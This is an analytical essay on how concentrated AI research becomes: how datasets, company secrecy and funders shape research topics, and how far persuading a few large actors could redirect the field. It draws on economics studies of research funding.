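An organisation that publishes few papers can still affect research if others test their systems on its data. AI researchers compare methods by running them on the same benchmark datasets, so the choice of dataset helps determine what counts as progress. If the benchmark tests how well systems label photographs, researchers who want a good result have a reason to work on labelling photographs.

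*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), a study of how researchers adopt and reuse datasets, found that a few institutions had introduced the datasets that most papers use. The study covered 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, according to Koch's (2023) summary of the same title.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that researchers' use of datasets is also uneven. The most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the most popular 5% were used in as many papers as the other 95%. Among datasets with first recorded results in 2018, the most popular 22% of language datasets and 21% of vision datasets accounted for half of the use. Use may become more uneven over time because popular datasets keep attracting researchers who want to compare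 their results with earlier ones.

*DataFinder* (2023) reports a similar pattern within each area of AI. Among papers that used a public dataset, more than half used at least one of the area's five most popular. In robotics, nearly half used KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car driving around a German city. The method for identifying datasets was designed to avoid false matches, even if that meant missing some real ones. If it missed obscure datasets more often than famous ones, these figures would overstate the concentration.

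The share of papers that use a dataset doesn't show how much research its maker controls. Five popular datasets might come from five institutions or from one. Once a dataset is public, its makers usually can't decide which methods people test on it. Their main influence comes earlier, when they choose the task and the measure of success. Making a dataset could be an inexpensive way to influence research, because a small university group can sometimes make one that thousands of others use.

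That influence can also fade. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) follows papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Use of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the 2012 contest, peaked in 2022, while datasets that test complex reasoning have since grown rapidly.

Software can spread in a similar way. *Study*, Eastwood's MIT article about the 2023 research, points out that academics widely use PyTorch and TensorFlow, toolkits that Meta and Google first developed for building AI systems. A count of papers would credit those companies for the papers that introduced the toolkits, but not for the work researchers did with them.

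### What companies no longer publish

The companies that build most of the notable models now release less information about them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without training code and only four with fully open-source training code. In 2020, about as many were released with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

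Access to the finished models has also changed. In 2025, 45 of the 95 models were released through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model without obtaining a copy. This was the most common kind of release. These records show what companies withheld, but not the internal rules or commercial reasons for withholding it.

Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because the developers of the largest models no longer report their size, rather than because models have stopped growing. Epoch AI can often estimate the computing power used in training without the developer's help, and those estimates have continued to rise.

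Unpublished research also lowers industry's apparent share of the field. Suppose that companies do a share *s* of all AI research and publish a fraction *p* of it, while everyone else publishes everything. Industry's share of published papers is then

$$o = \frac{ps}{ps + 1 - s}$$

and solving for its share of all research gives

$$s = \frac{o}{o + p(1-o)}$$

Industry's share of papers in 2024 was 11.5%. If companies published half of their research, they did about 21% of all research. If they published a quarter, they did 34%, and if they published a tenth, 57%. Nobody knows what fraction companies publish, and it surely differs between them, so we can't tell from the share of papers how much of the research they do.

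When companies publish a smaller share of their work, they can appear to be doing less research. If companies did 21% of all research throughout but went from publishing half of their work to publishing a quarter, their share of papers would fall from 11.5% to about 6%. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers could have declined for a similar reason. It fell while companies were building most of the notable models and OpenAI's research budget was growing quickly.

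Secrecy affects comparisons between companies as well. In measuring adopted methods, Cottier and colleagues could trace a method only if somebody had published it, and could check its use only in models with public documentation. If OpenAI developed an important method and kept it secret, their measure would miss it. Their publication rankings also omit Anthropic, which was too new to appear, even though they estimated that its Claude 2 had one of the three largest training runs on record.

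This problem affects counts of models less, because a company usually has to announce a model to sell access to it. The counts still leave out systems that a company uses only internally.

### How many organisations make up half

OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic built 49 of the 95 notable models of 2025, just over half. The four institutions with the most papers among the 100 most-cited of 2024 contributed to at most 24 of them. Persuading every company in the world would directly reach only about 11.5% of all AI papers, though it would also affect academics who work with company models.

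Which organisations to approach therefore depends on what someone wants to change. OpenAI is the obvious place to start for the notable models, but it publishes a very small part of the literature. Google is prominent in both model building and publishing. An outsider who wanted to change what academics study would have to persuade researchers at a great many universities, or introduce a dataset that they all want to use.

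## When a large share gives influence

OpenAI built the most notable models of 2025, and China's largest science funder is named most often in one count of funding statements. These rankings don't show what would happen if an outsider won over either organisation's leaders, because that depends on what the leaders can change and how everyone else reacts.

### Four conditions

A large share gives influence only if the actor can choose topics, as some funders of AI research clearly can. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Both mainly targeted technical work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. The paper also argues that funders should allow for the higher cost of research with human participants. Otherwise, even a funder with no preference between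 topics affects the mix of research, because a grant that covers a year of computer experiments may cover only a few months of interviews.

The actor also has to be open to persuasion and not already in agreement. It is easy to convince a foundation to fund work it already planned to fund, but doing so has no effect.

A large share gives influence only if other actors don't cancel the change. Suppose a foundation starts spending $10 million a year on the social consequences of AI. A public agency then concludes that the subject no longer needs its help and moves $4 million to robotics. The subject has gained only $6 million, a displacement of 40%.

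Finally, an actor has more influence if others follow its lead. An actor with 30% of the field can make a noticeable difference alone, but one with 1% needs imitators. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* suggests that researchers might imitate a company that isn't paying them partly because the industry's incentives can affect which answers lead to grants, awards and tenure.

### Who chooses the topics

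Suppose the head of a large public agency wants AI researchers to pay more attention to long-term consequences. If the agency funds researchers' own proposals through peer review, she can't just order them to. She can open a new programme, change the criteria or invite different reviewers, but the rest of the budget will still depend on thousands of choices by applicants and reviewers.

At an agency such as DARPA, programme managers choose a problem and then look for people to work on it. One manager can redirect a whole programme, so an outsider has far fewer people to convince. But the relevant share of funding is that programme's, which may be a small part of the agency's budget. A successor with other interests can also drop the subject.

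In principle, company executives have the most freedom, since they can move staff and chips to a new topic without waiting for applicants or reviewers. But competition limits how much of that freedom they can use. Researchers who study the long-term consequences of AI are not improving the next model, and they use chips that could be serving customers. An executive who worries about those consequences might still give the work only a few per cent of the research budget, for fear of falling behind a rival who doesn't share the worry. A company without close rivals could give more.

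### A simple model

A formula can combine these conditions. It is only an illustration: it comes from no published study, and the numbers in it are invented.

$$\text{Expected change} = p \times s \times d \times e \times (1-x) \times (1+m)$$

The result is the fraction of the field's research that changes topic, on average, after one attempt at persuasion.

| Factor | Meaning | Large company | Small foundation |
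|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of persuading the actor | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| *s* | Actor's share of the field | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| *d* | Part of its research or money that it redirects | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| *e* | Part of the redirected work that truly changes topic | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| *x* | Displacement by others | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *m* | Imitation, as a fraction of the change that remains after displacement | 0 | 0.5 |
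| | Expected change | about 0.0002 | about 0.0012 |

In a field of 100,000 researchers, approaching the company would lead about 19 people to change topic on average, and approaching the foundation would lead about 122 to do so. The foundation has the larger effect, even though the company is thirty times its size, because it is fifteen times as likely to agree and redirects ten times as large a share of its resources.

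The company and the foundation reach these averages in quite different ways. The company agrees only 2% of the time, but when it does, about 960 researchers change topic. The foundation agrees nearly a third of the time, and about 405 researchers then change topic.

If the chance of persuading the company is 0.2 instead of 0.02, the expected change rises to about 0.0019, or 192 researchers, and the company ranks above the other actor. The two actors' expected changes are equal when the company's chance is a little under 13%. The choice between the actors depends on whether that chance is 5% or 15%, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which before trying.

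Persuasion takes time and money, so a fair comparison divides the expected change by the cost of the attempt. Even with the higher chance of success, the company is the better choice only if approaching it costs less than about 1.6 times as much as approaching the foundation.

Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, which they probably aren't. An executive who would never redirect 5% of the company's research might agree to redirect 0.5%, but the chance of agreement would have to be ten times as high to produce the same expected change. Imitation is also likely to depend on which group changes first. If other groups tend to follow the company, its *m* could be well above zero, and an *m* of 1 would double its expected change.

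The more actors differ in how easy they are to approach and persuade, how willing they are to move their money and how likely others are to imitate them, the less a table of shares helps in deciding whom to approach first. If they were alike in all these respects, the expected change from approaching each one would be proportional to its share. It would then make sense to start with the largest, as Muehlhauser and Sinick's argument implies.

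### Coordinating a few competitors

Concentration might also make agreements easier. The heads of three companies can meet, promise to spend more on a neglected problem and check whether the others have done so, which would be much harder with three hundred companies.

Economic theory offers some support for preferring a small number of firms. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, model firms that choose between a difficult but valuable project and an easier one that is worth less. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug 6 if nobody has invented anything yet, and the invention of either halves the value of the other. Inventing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13 in total, while inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. But a firm that is one of *N* equals has only a 1/*N* chance of making the second invention, so it cares mostly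 about making the first, and the drug is quicker. Competition adds this amount to the attraction of the drug:

$$(N-1)(\lambda_B \pi_B - \lambda_A \pi_A)$$

Here *A* is the vaccine and *B* is the drug, π is the payoff for inventing either one first, and λ is the speed at which one firm working full time invents it.

The example doesn't include speeds, so suppose one firm needs a year on average for the vaccine and half a year for the drug. The speeds are then 1 and 2 per year, and the formula gives 0 for one firm, 2 for two firms and 4 for three. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the paper's condition for every firm to work on the vaccine holds with one or two firms but not with three. Starting with the vaccine would be better for society in all three cases.

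Bryan and colleagues also estimated how much racing mattered in the first half of 2020, when firms were rushing into Covid-19 research. The best allocation for society would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines, but only 10.2% of that gap remained when the researchers assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions. Racing was therefore a smaller problem than firms' inability to collect everything a vaccine is worth to society, which having fewer firms would not fix.

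AI companies are likely to do too little research on the consequences of AI. A company that studied the long-term social effects would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone else. This might be true even of a single AI company with no rivals. In *Distorted Innovation*, a paper based on a 2023 lecture, Acemoglu argues that differences in profit margins and effects on third parties can systematically distort the direction of innovation.

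In this model, giving more money to the whole field worsens racing by attracting more competitors. Bryan and colleagues recommend subsidies for particular kinds of research, advance commitments to buy the most valuable inventions, and exemptions from competition law for joint research. Prizes are less promising. Bryan and Lemus (2017) conclude in *The direction of innovation* that patents and prizes may fail to correct the direction of research, because an effective policy must account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A donor who offered a prize for AI safety research might pay for the easiest work that met the rules.

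A donor could even leave the field doing less of the work the donor wanted. Bryan and colleagues note that a large non-profit that enters the race and works on the right project may push companies further towards quick projects. Displacement in the formula for expected change could then exceed 1.

### Influence in the other direction

Companies that can easily coordinate can also do so to resist change. Myers West argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, a 2024 essay from the AI Now Institute, that a handful of firms have shown they will use their economic power to stop policy from disrupting their business. They have also created their own forums for setting standards. If the leading companies all profit from building larger models, each will probably refuse a request to build smaller ones, so approaching five may be hardly better than approaching one.

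Myers West doesn't think the direction of AI is fixed. She points out that AI has meant expert systems, robotics, neural networks and now large-scale AI at different times. She hopes for change through national enforcement combined with international coordination, and says nothing about persuading executives. Someone who follows her advice would need to persuade a legislature, since a law doesn't need a company's consent. Concentration among companies affects the chance of doing so mainly by giving them more to spend on opposing the law.

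The companies may also end up influencing critics who try to influence them. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study such systems therefore depend on the companies, which gives the companies influence over what anyone knows about AI. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished people who dissented. Researchers who hope to influence a company may need its data or chips far more than it needs their approval, which in Emerson's terms gives the company power over them.

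Whittaker's claim about scientific breakthroughs is debatable, since the Transformer was a new design as well as a product of a rich laboratory. But her point about dependence doesn't rely on that claim.

*Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) uses medical history and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting any of its members, if researchers use a variety of methods and careers depend on merit. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, a company supports researchers whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. They publish more, win promotion and become more prominent.

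Suppose two equally honest researchers each publish two papers a year, until a company's grant lets one of them publish four. A public agency that rewards productivity will then prefer that researcher too. For this reason, according to the 2017 study, independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with additional restrictions.

Companies can also pay for good research that draws attention away from their products. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded work on the link between inactivity and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels that discourage users from sharing undesirable posts, which shifted the emphasis from the platforms' design to users' behaviour. Something milder may be happening in AI safety, where *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*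 finds that corporate research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems such as bias once a system is in use. The reason could also be innocent, since developers have better access than anyone else to models before release.

*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) adds that a grant from a well-known company brings prestige as well as money, so the company can advance the careers of researchers who support its aims. The paper proposes that companies give to institutions instead of named individuals. This would weaken the company's control over which researchers succeed, though a university that hoped for another gift might still try to please the company.

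These criticisms support the claim that large actors can influence a field, but weaken the claim that outsiders can influence those actors. However, other funders can also use selection. A foundation could look for researchers who already care about long-term consequences and help them publish, without changing anyone's mind. This would change few topics at first, so *e* would be low. The effect would come later, as those researchers trained students and joined review panels.

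### Mistakes by a few funders

A field that is easy to steer is also easy to steer in the wrong direction. Imagine a promising idea that sounds odd, so that any one funder has only a 20% chance of supporting it. If a single funder controls all the money, the idea has a 20% chance of getting support. With ten funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one will support it is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

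The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. If each funder has a 20% chance of adopting a misguided priority, a field with a single funder has a 20% chance of committing entirely to it. With ten independent funders, the chance that all of them adopt it is about one in ten million. In both cases, an average of 20% of the money goes to the misguided priority.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to Genesis, a US government programme to build shared AI infrastructure for science. The essay argues that science benefits from thousands of researchers following their own curiosity, which is inefficient but produces surprises such as penicillin. Genesis instead reflects the priorities of the institutions that built it, at a time when the federal administration was moving the Department of Energy away from climate research. The essay predicts that if such infrastructure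 becomes the main way of doing science, research outside the programme's agenda will be slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids it. It doesn't show that this has already happened.

The calculation with ten funders depends heavily on their independence. If they use the same reviewers and follow the same fashions, they may behave almost like one funder, and an index of concentration would not reveal it. A single funder can also support a variety of projects. Avin (2017), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, simulated researchers exploring a landscape of possible projects under one central funding body. On large landscapes, choosing some projects at random did better than relying on reviewers' judgement alone. Although this is a simulation result, the reason is plausible, as reviewers tend to favour areas they already know. A lottery would also make the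 funder harder to influence, since there would be nobody to persuade about the part of the budget it allocated.

Diverse methods better protect a field against honest mistakes by its funders, but they also make it more exposed to a funder who picks researchers to get a particular answer. In the 2017 model of industrial selection, a company can only favour the researchers who suit it if their methods differ from the rest.

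### Whether donors should steer research

Even if a few donors could turn AI research in a useful direction, it isn't obvious that they have the right to. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society*, the political theorist Reich (2016) describes foundations as institutions that give the wealthy a privileged voice, face little accountability, receive generous tax subsidies and can be bound for ever by their donors' wishes. He still defends foundations that pay for long-term experiments in social policy, which he calls their "discovery" role. Research on the distant consequences of AI seems to fit that role well, since voters and shareholders usually want quicker results.

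Reich doesn't want to limit how large foundations can grow. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his reply to critics in Boston Review, he calls the Gates Foundation's $3 billion of annual grants "puny" beside the more than $350 billion a year that companies and the federal government spend on research and development. That is less than 1%, about the same share as the foundation in the worked example. But donors look for leverage points so that they can have an effect out of proportion to their spending. If a donor finds one, its small budget doesn't show that its influence is small.

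Others disagree about whether foundations are unaccountable. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* objects that the charge views accountability too formally, because even federal judges respond to informal pressure. Reich accepts that a foundation may worry about its reputation, but he thinks this makes it avoid risks and seek approval, which undermines the discovery role that justified it. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, also in Boston Review, doubts that discovery does more than partly offset the harm foundations do to democracy.

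Universities may also defer to donors without being asked. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* warns that a university that needs a foundation's money may let the foundation's preferences affect its curriculum and hiring. It suggests keeping donors off decision-making boards and requiring broad support within the university for the project and the relationship with the donor. Rules like these would reduce a donor's leverage, so a donor who accepted them would have to rely more on making a good case.

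The people who pay for AI safety work face the same objections. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an organisation to watch for signs that people are losing control of AI systems, at a cost of about $50 million over its first two or three years. It recommends that most of the money come from philanthropists, because an organisation that monitors AI companies shouldn't depend on them. It concedes that these philanthropists answer to no electorate, hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the danger, and can withdraw their support faster than elections change a government. Most of them are in the United States, with a second group in the United Kingdom. An attempt to use the concentration of AI research to influence the field could therefore depend on donors who are also highly concentrated.

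## Studies of whether funding changes what researchers study

The formula in the last section used invented numbers for how much research a funder can redirect. Economists have estimated some of these numbers, mostly for American medical research, where many scientists get most of their funding from the NIH. Comparable work on AI describes what different groups study but provides weaker evidence of how funding affects their choices.

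### Paying scientists to change topic

The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for one narrow subject such as children's brain tumours. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new subject.

Myers first had to find out whether a targeted grant changes the winner's research at all. Simply comparing winners with losers would be misleading, because winners tend to write better proposals. In his appendix, Myers describes a solution that uses the way the NIH divides its work. Panels organised by scientific field score the applications, which then compete for the budgets of institutes organised by disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of being funded because one institute has less money that year.

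Myers reports in his summary of the study, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), that winners published more than losers with proposals of equal quality, and that the winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. A scientist deciding whether to enter a competition weighs the money on offer against the trouble of moving away from earlier work. Myers could infer this trade-off because he knew how much each call offered, how similar it was to each scientist's previous research, and who entered. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants.

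I would treat that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of a one-standard-deviation change, "a qualitatively small difference", at an extra $1 million a year, or a fourfold increase in funds. The published paper's abstract has no dollar figure. The $4 million is also odd because changes of 30% are common in the data, yet each call offered only $2–3 million in total. Presumably many scientists who move that far have reasons besides the money, or find it easier to move than most of their colleagues do, so a funder who could identify them would pay less.

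*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that similarity to past work mattered far more than money in whether scientists applied to a funding call, and this finding doesn't depend on the exact price. The effect of being in the top 1% for similarity to a call was about 100 times as large as the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore mostly attracts people already working on something very close to its subject.

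This can still change a field, because scientists near the subject can do more work on it even if hardly anyone else switches to it. Myers also finds that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But this approach requires enough people already working near the subject, and AI safety had very few in 2014. Estimated spending in the field that year was less than half of what Myers calculates it would cost to move one medical scientist by 30%.

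### When federal money disappears

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied 61 federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. Agencies often make such cuts because of an unexpected shortfall, sometimes after Congress has earmarked money for something unrelated, so a cut doesn't necessarily mean that the field had become less promising. Babina and colleagues compared about 1,300 people who had relied on one of these programmes for more than half of their funding with 16,700 people who relied on 210 programmes that never had a cut of that size. Everyone in the sample worked at one of 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017.

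| Outcome for an affected researcher | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | – | −28% |
| Funding from all sources | – | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that get any | – | +29% |
| Publications per year | 0.30 | −15% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | 0.23% | roughly doubled |
| Chance of starting a high-tech company in a given year | 0.23% | −80% |
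| Chance of working at a university | 50% | about −30% |

The programmes recovered in under three years, but the researchers' federal funding stayed lower. The effects came from people who had no recent award at the time of the cut, as one would expect if lack of money caused the effects. Increases in funding had the opposite effects, though the estimates were noisier.

Some of these percentages are imprecise because the events are so rare. At the average rate, 1,300 people would together start only about three high-tech companies a year. Based on the published standard error, the 95% interval for the effect on starting these companies runs from about 13% to more than 100% of the average rate. For publications, the interval is 4% to 27%.

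Federal sources supplied 80% of the average researcher's money, so a 28% federal loss would by itself have reduced the total by about 22%. The total fell by 14%, which suggests that other funders replaced more than a third of the loss. This estimate is rough and may well be too high, because the 29% increase in private money, which averaged 13% of the total, would account for less than half of that replacement.

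The new money also came on different terms. Federal grants typically leave researchers free to use their results, whereas company contracts give the sponsor broad rights over them. More than 40% of privately owned patents went to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if owners and funders were matched at random. The lost papers were more often basic research and highly cited. The replacement funding therefore didn't restore the same research, and the displacement term in the influence formula can't capture that difference.

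Babina and colleagues measured the kinds of output researchers produced, not the topics they studied, so a researcher might have patented more while working on the same problem. Their publication data also cover only biomedicine, but one of their examples concerns computing. In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, citing the growth of company funding as one reason. If computing followed the same pattern as medical research, companies would have replaced only part of that money and wanted more control over the results.

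### When a leading scientist dies

A dominant group may shape a field just by being there. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying the small subfields around 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They identified each subfield by using the text and subject keywords of the scientist's recent papers to find related work by others. They then matched these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

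After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers beforehand, so these changes imply a rise of about 5% in the whole subfield. The direct estimate is similar, at 5.2%, but is too imprecise to rule out no change. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

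Most of the new papers came from people who had worked in other fields. The papers addressed mainstream questions in the subfield but drew on more recent ideas and mostly didn't cite the dead scientist. They were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered fields where surviving collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

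These results give mixed support to the idea of changing a field through its leaders. The leader clearly matters, but persuading a leader is different from losing one. The collaborators, who are the most likely to follow a persuaded leader, wrote only about a ninth of the papers. The other researchers did not rely on the leader for direction, and some of the best potential contributors stayed out of the subfield partly because of the leader's prominence.

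### How far these results apply to AI

Changing research topics is probably easier in AI than in medicine. Myers attributes the high cost of redirecting medical scientists partly to their long, specialised training. A machine learning researcher can often try the same methods on a new problem within weeks. AI also has a larger supply of newcomers, who have less earlier work to abandon. A funder who pays for doctoral students might therefore redirect much more research per dollar than the NIH does by funding established scientists.

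The importance of similarity should carry over better, because people apply for grants that suit what they already know. A new call for research on the long-term consequences of AI will probably attract researchers who work on robustness, verification or the ethics of AI, and few who design faster chips.

Most people with new AI doctorates already go to companies, which pay high salaries, so a cut in public funding could push AI researchers out of universities faster than it did the people in the Babina study. Their new employers would then choose their topics. A grant meant to keep someone at a university has to compete with company pay. A company could easily afford the price Myers estimated for getting a researcher to change topics, since OpenAI spent $4 million on research and development roughly every two hours in 2025. But a researcher who dislikes the new topic can leave for a rival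 company.

Grants are less useful when researchers lack computing power. A grant that funds a biology laboratory for several years might pay for only a small part of one large training run. Academics may ignore questions that can only be studied on frontier systems, however generous the grant, and access to a model or to chips would do more to change what they study. Theory and interviews need little computing power, so grants for them could work much as they do in other fields.

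The study of eminent scientists is the hardest to apply to companies. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending its findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where the cost of equipment can concentrate the work in a handful of large teams. Frontier model development looks more like particle physics than like the small subfields they studied. A company that loses its most famous researcher still has its chips, staff and unpublished results, so outsiders gain much less room to enter the field. I would expect a result closer to the medical one in an academic subfield of AI formed around one or two professors.

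### Whether AI research has become narrower

Companies might narrow AI research by concentrating on methods that suit their data and computers. *A narrowing of AI research?*, by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, examined this with papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They used a program to group words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. This produced 750 topics, of which they discarded 193 as too general or too hard to interpret. They could then describe each paper as a mixture of topics and add up the mixtures for a year, a company or a university.

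They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly research is spread over the topics, and one version of it is the HHI with topics in place of funders. The Rao-Stirling index also takes account of how different the topics are:

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of topic *i*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, which is large if they seldom appear in the same paper. If every distance were 1, *D* would equal 1 minus the HHI.

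Suppose a field is divided equally between recognising faces and recognising road signs, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2. Then *D* is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If symbolic logic replaces road signs, at a distance of 0.9 from face recognition, *D* is 0.45. The HHI is 0.5 in both cases. If face recognition then grows to 90% of the field with symbolic logic, *D* drops to 0.16.

The remaining measure, Weitzman's, adds up the distances between topics and ignores how much work each receives. It wouldn't change in that last step, because logic would still be one of the topics. A field can therefore score well on it even when almost everyone works on the same thing, as long as a few people work on a wide range of unusual topics. Klinger and colleagues calculated each measure with three different settings so that their answer wouldn't depend on one definition.

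"A Narrowing of AI Research?" concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Stagnation is a weaker finding than the narrowing in the title, but it occurred while the field was growing very quickly. About 60% of the AI papers in the study's collection appeared after 2018. Vision and language topics took a larger share of research, while symbolic methods and some statistical ones lost ground.

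Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did relatively little on other methods, health applications, or the social and ethical implications of AI. Yet topics associated with computers and society, which include ethics, education and health, had grown as a share of the field as a whole.

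The obvious rival explanation for the fall in diversity is that deep learning worked better. Researchers are right to drop a method when another one beats it, and in that case the fall is a by-product of progress. This explanation has become stronger since 2020, because the large language models that now dominate the field are also deep learning systems.

Klinger and colleagues can reasonably reply that a field that had kept only its most successful methods in 1995 might have lost the ideas behind deep learning. Many of the key ones date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, with the help of graphics chips designed for video games. Success also attracts investment in more data and better hardware, which makes the successful method harder to beat. Deep learning could have been the best method available and still have received more than its ideal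 share of research. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older technique for searching through possible moves.

Deep learning's success alone is less able to explain the difference between companies and universities, because academics could read the same results. But the difference doesn't show that company money changed anyone's topic, because companies had the data and computers that deep learning needs and could have hired people who already specialised in it. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and it has no equivalent of Myers's comparison between winners and equally good losers.

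Others have tended to assume that funding changes what researchers study. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding write that one can assume researchers steer their work, consciously or not, towards what is valuable to companies. This assumption is plausible, and a company could help test it by sharing records of applicants it narrowly rejected for grants or fellowships.

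A company's influence on research is sometimes visible in an individual case. Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, and the dispute ended in what Klinger and colleagues describe as the dismissal of two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Such a case could discourage other employees from starting similar work, and the projects they never began would not appear in counts of published papers.

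### Values in influential papers

A narrow range of topics could also result from what researchers think makes a paper good. Birhane and colleagues studied this by reading highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, describes the method. The group chose papers from before (2008 and 2009) and after (2018 and 2019) the rise of deep learning. They drew up a list of values, then marked which ones each paper promoted in its abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion.

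Deciding whether a paper promotes a value takes judgement, so the group reported how far its readers agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is how often they agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.61. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, that means they actually agreed about 80% of the time. That is respectable for this kind of work, but it leaves many doubtful cases.

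*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) summarises an early version of the results, from 2021. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87 of 100 papers. Generalisation, efficiency, interpretability and novelty were also common. According to the summary, an emphasis on performance reinforces itself because influential papers set the direction for later ones.

Companies can't be solely responsible for this emphasis on performance. Most papers at leading conferences in those years had no company author, so many academics must have stressed performance too, unless the most cited papers were overwhelmingly corporate. Anyone who persuaded a few companies to care about social consequences would still face academic reviewers who want better benchmark results.

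The sample is too small to show much about change over time. If the 100 papers were split evenly, with about 50 in each period, a value found in half of a period's papers would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Highly cited papers also tend to be ones that others found useful, and a method that performs well is easy to use.

Software can now cover far more papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) tracks the values expressed in abstracts from different parts of computer science over time. It leaves how those values relate to funding sources to future work, so it doesn't show whether a change of funder would alter them.

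### New topics and new labels

All of these methods have trouble when researchers change how they describe their work but not the work itself. Suppose that 1,000 papers a year are about AI safety and another 10,000 are about making image recognition more robust. If a large funder announces a safety programme and a tenth of the robustness researchers start calling their work safety, a keyword search will find twice as many safety papers as before, and the funder could claim success even though nobody had run a different experiment.

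Conference rules can have the same effect. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the possible broader impact of their research on society. Purely technical papers then needed a few sentences about social consequences, so any search that included those sentences would have shown a sudden rise in interest.

The topic model in the arXiv study is partly protected against this because it uses groups of words rather than single terms. But it still relies on abstracts, and authors decide what goes into them. Programs that detect values in abstracts have the same weakness.

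Azoulay and colleagues point out that the words authors choose for titles and abstracts may reflect their aspirations rather than the scientific content. Medical research partly avoids this problem because professional indexers at the US National Library of Medicine read each paper and assign its keywords based only on its scientific content. On arXiv, authors pick the subject categories themselves.

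A paper's references can also help show whether the research has changed. After an eminent scientist died, the growth in the subfield came from papers that cited only work from outside it, which is good evidence that the newcomers had brought different ideas. If researchers had only added the word "safety" to a robustness paper, it would probably cite the same earlier papers, use the same datasets and report the same kind of result. Someone evaluating a funding programme could compare the references, datasets and types of result in each grant holder's papers before and after the award, and do the same for unsuccessful applicants of similar quality. The second comparison is necessary because a whole field may take up a new dataset at once.

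The change that Myers measured faded after four to five years, which is hard to interpret. Scientists may have moved to the new subject and gone back when the money ran out, or some may have described their usual research in the funder's terms until they no longer needed to. If some did the latter, redirecting research costs more than the results suggest.

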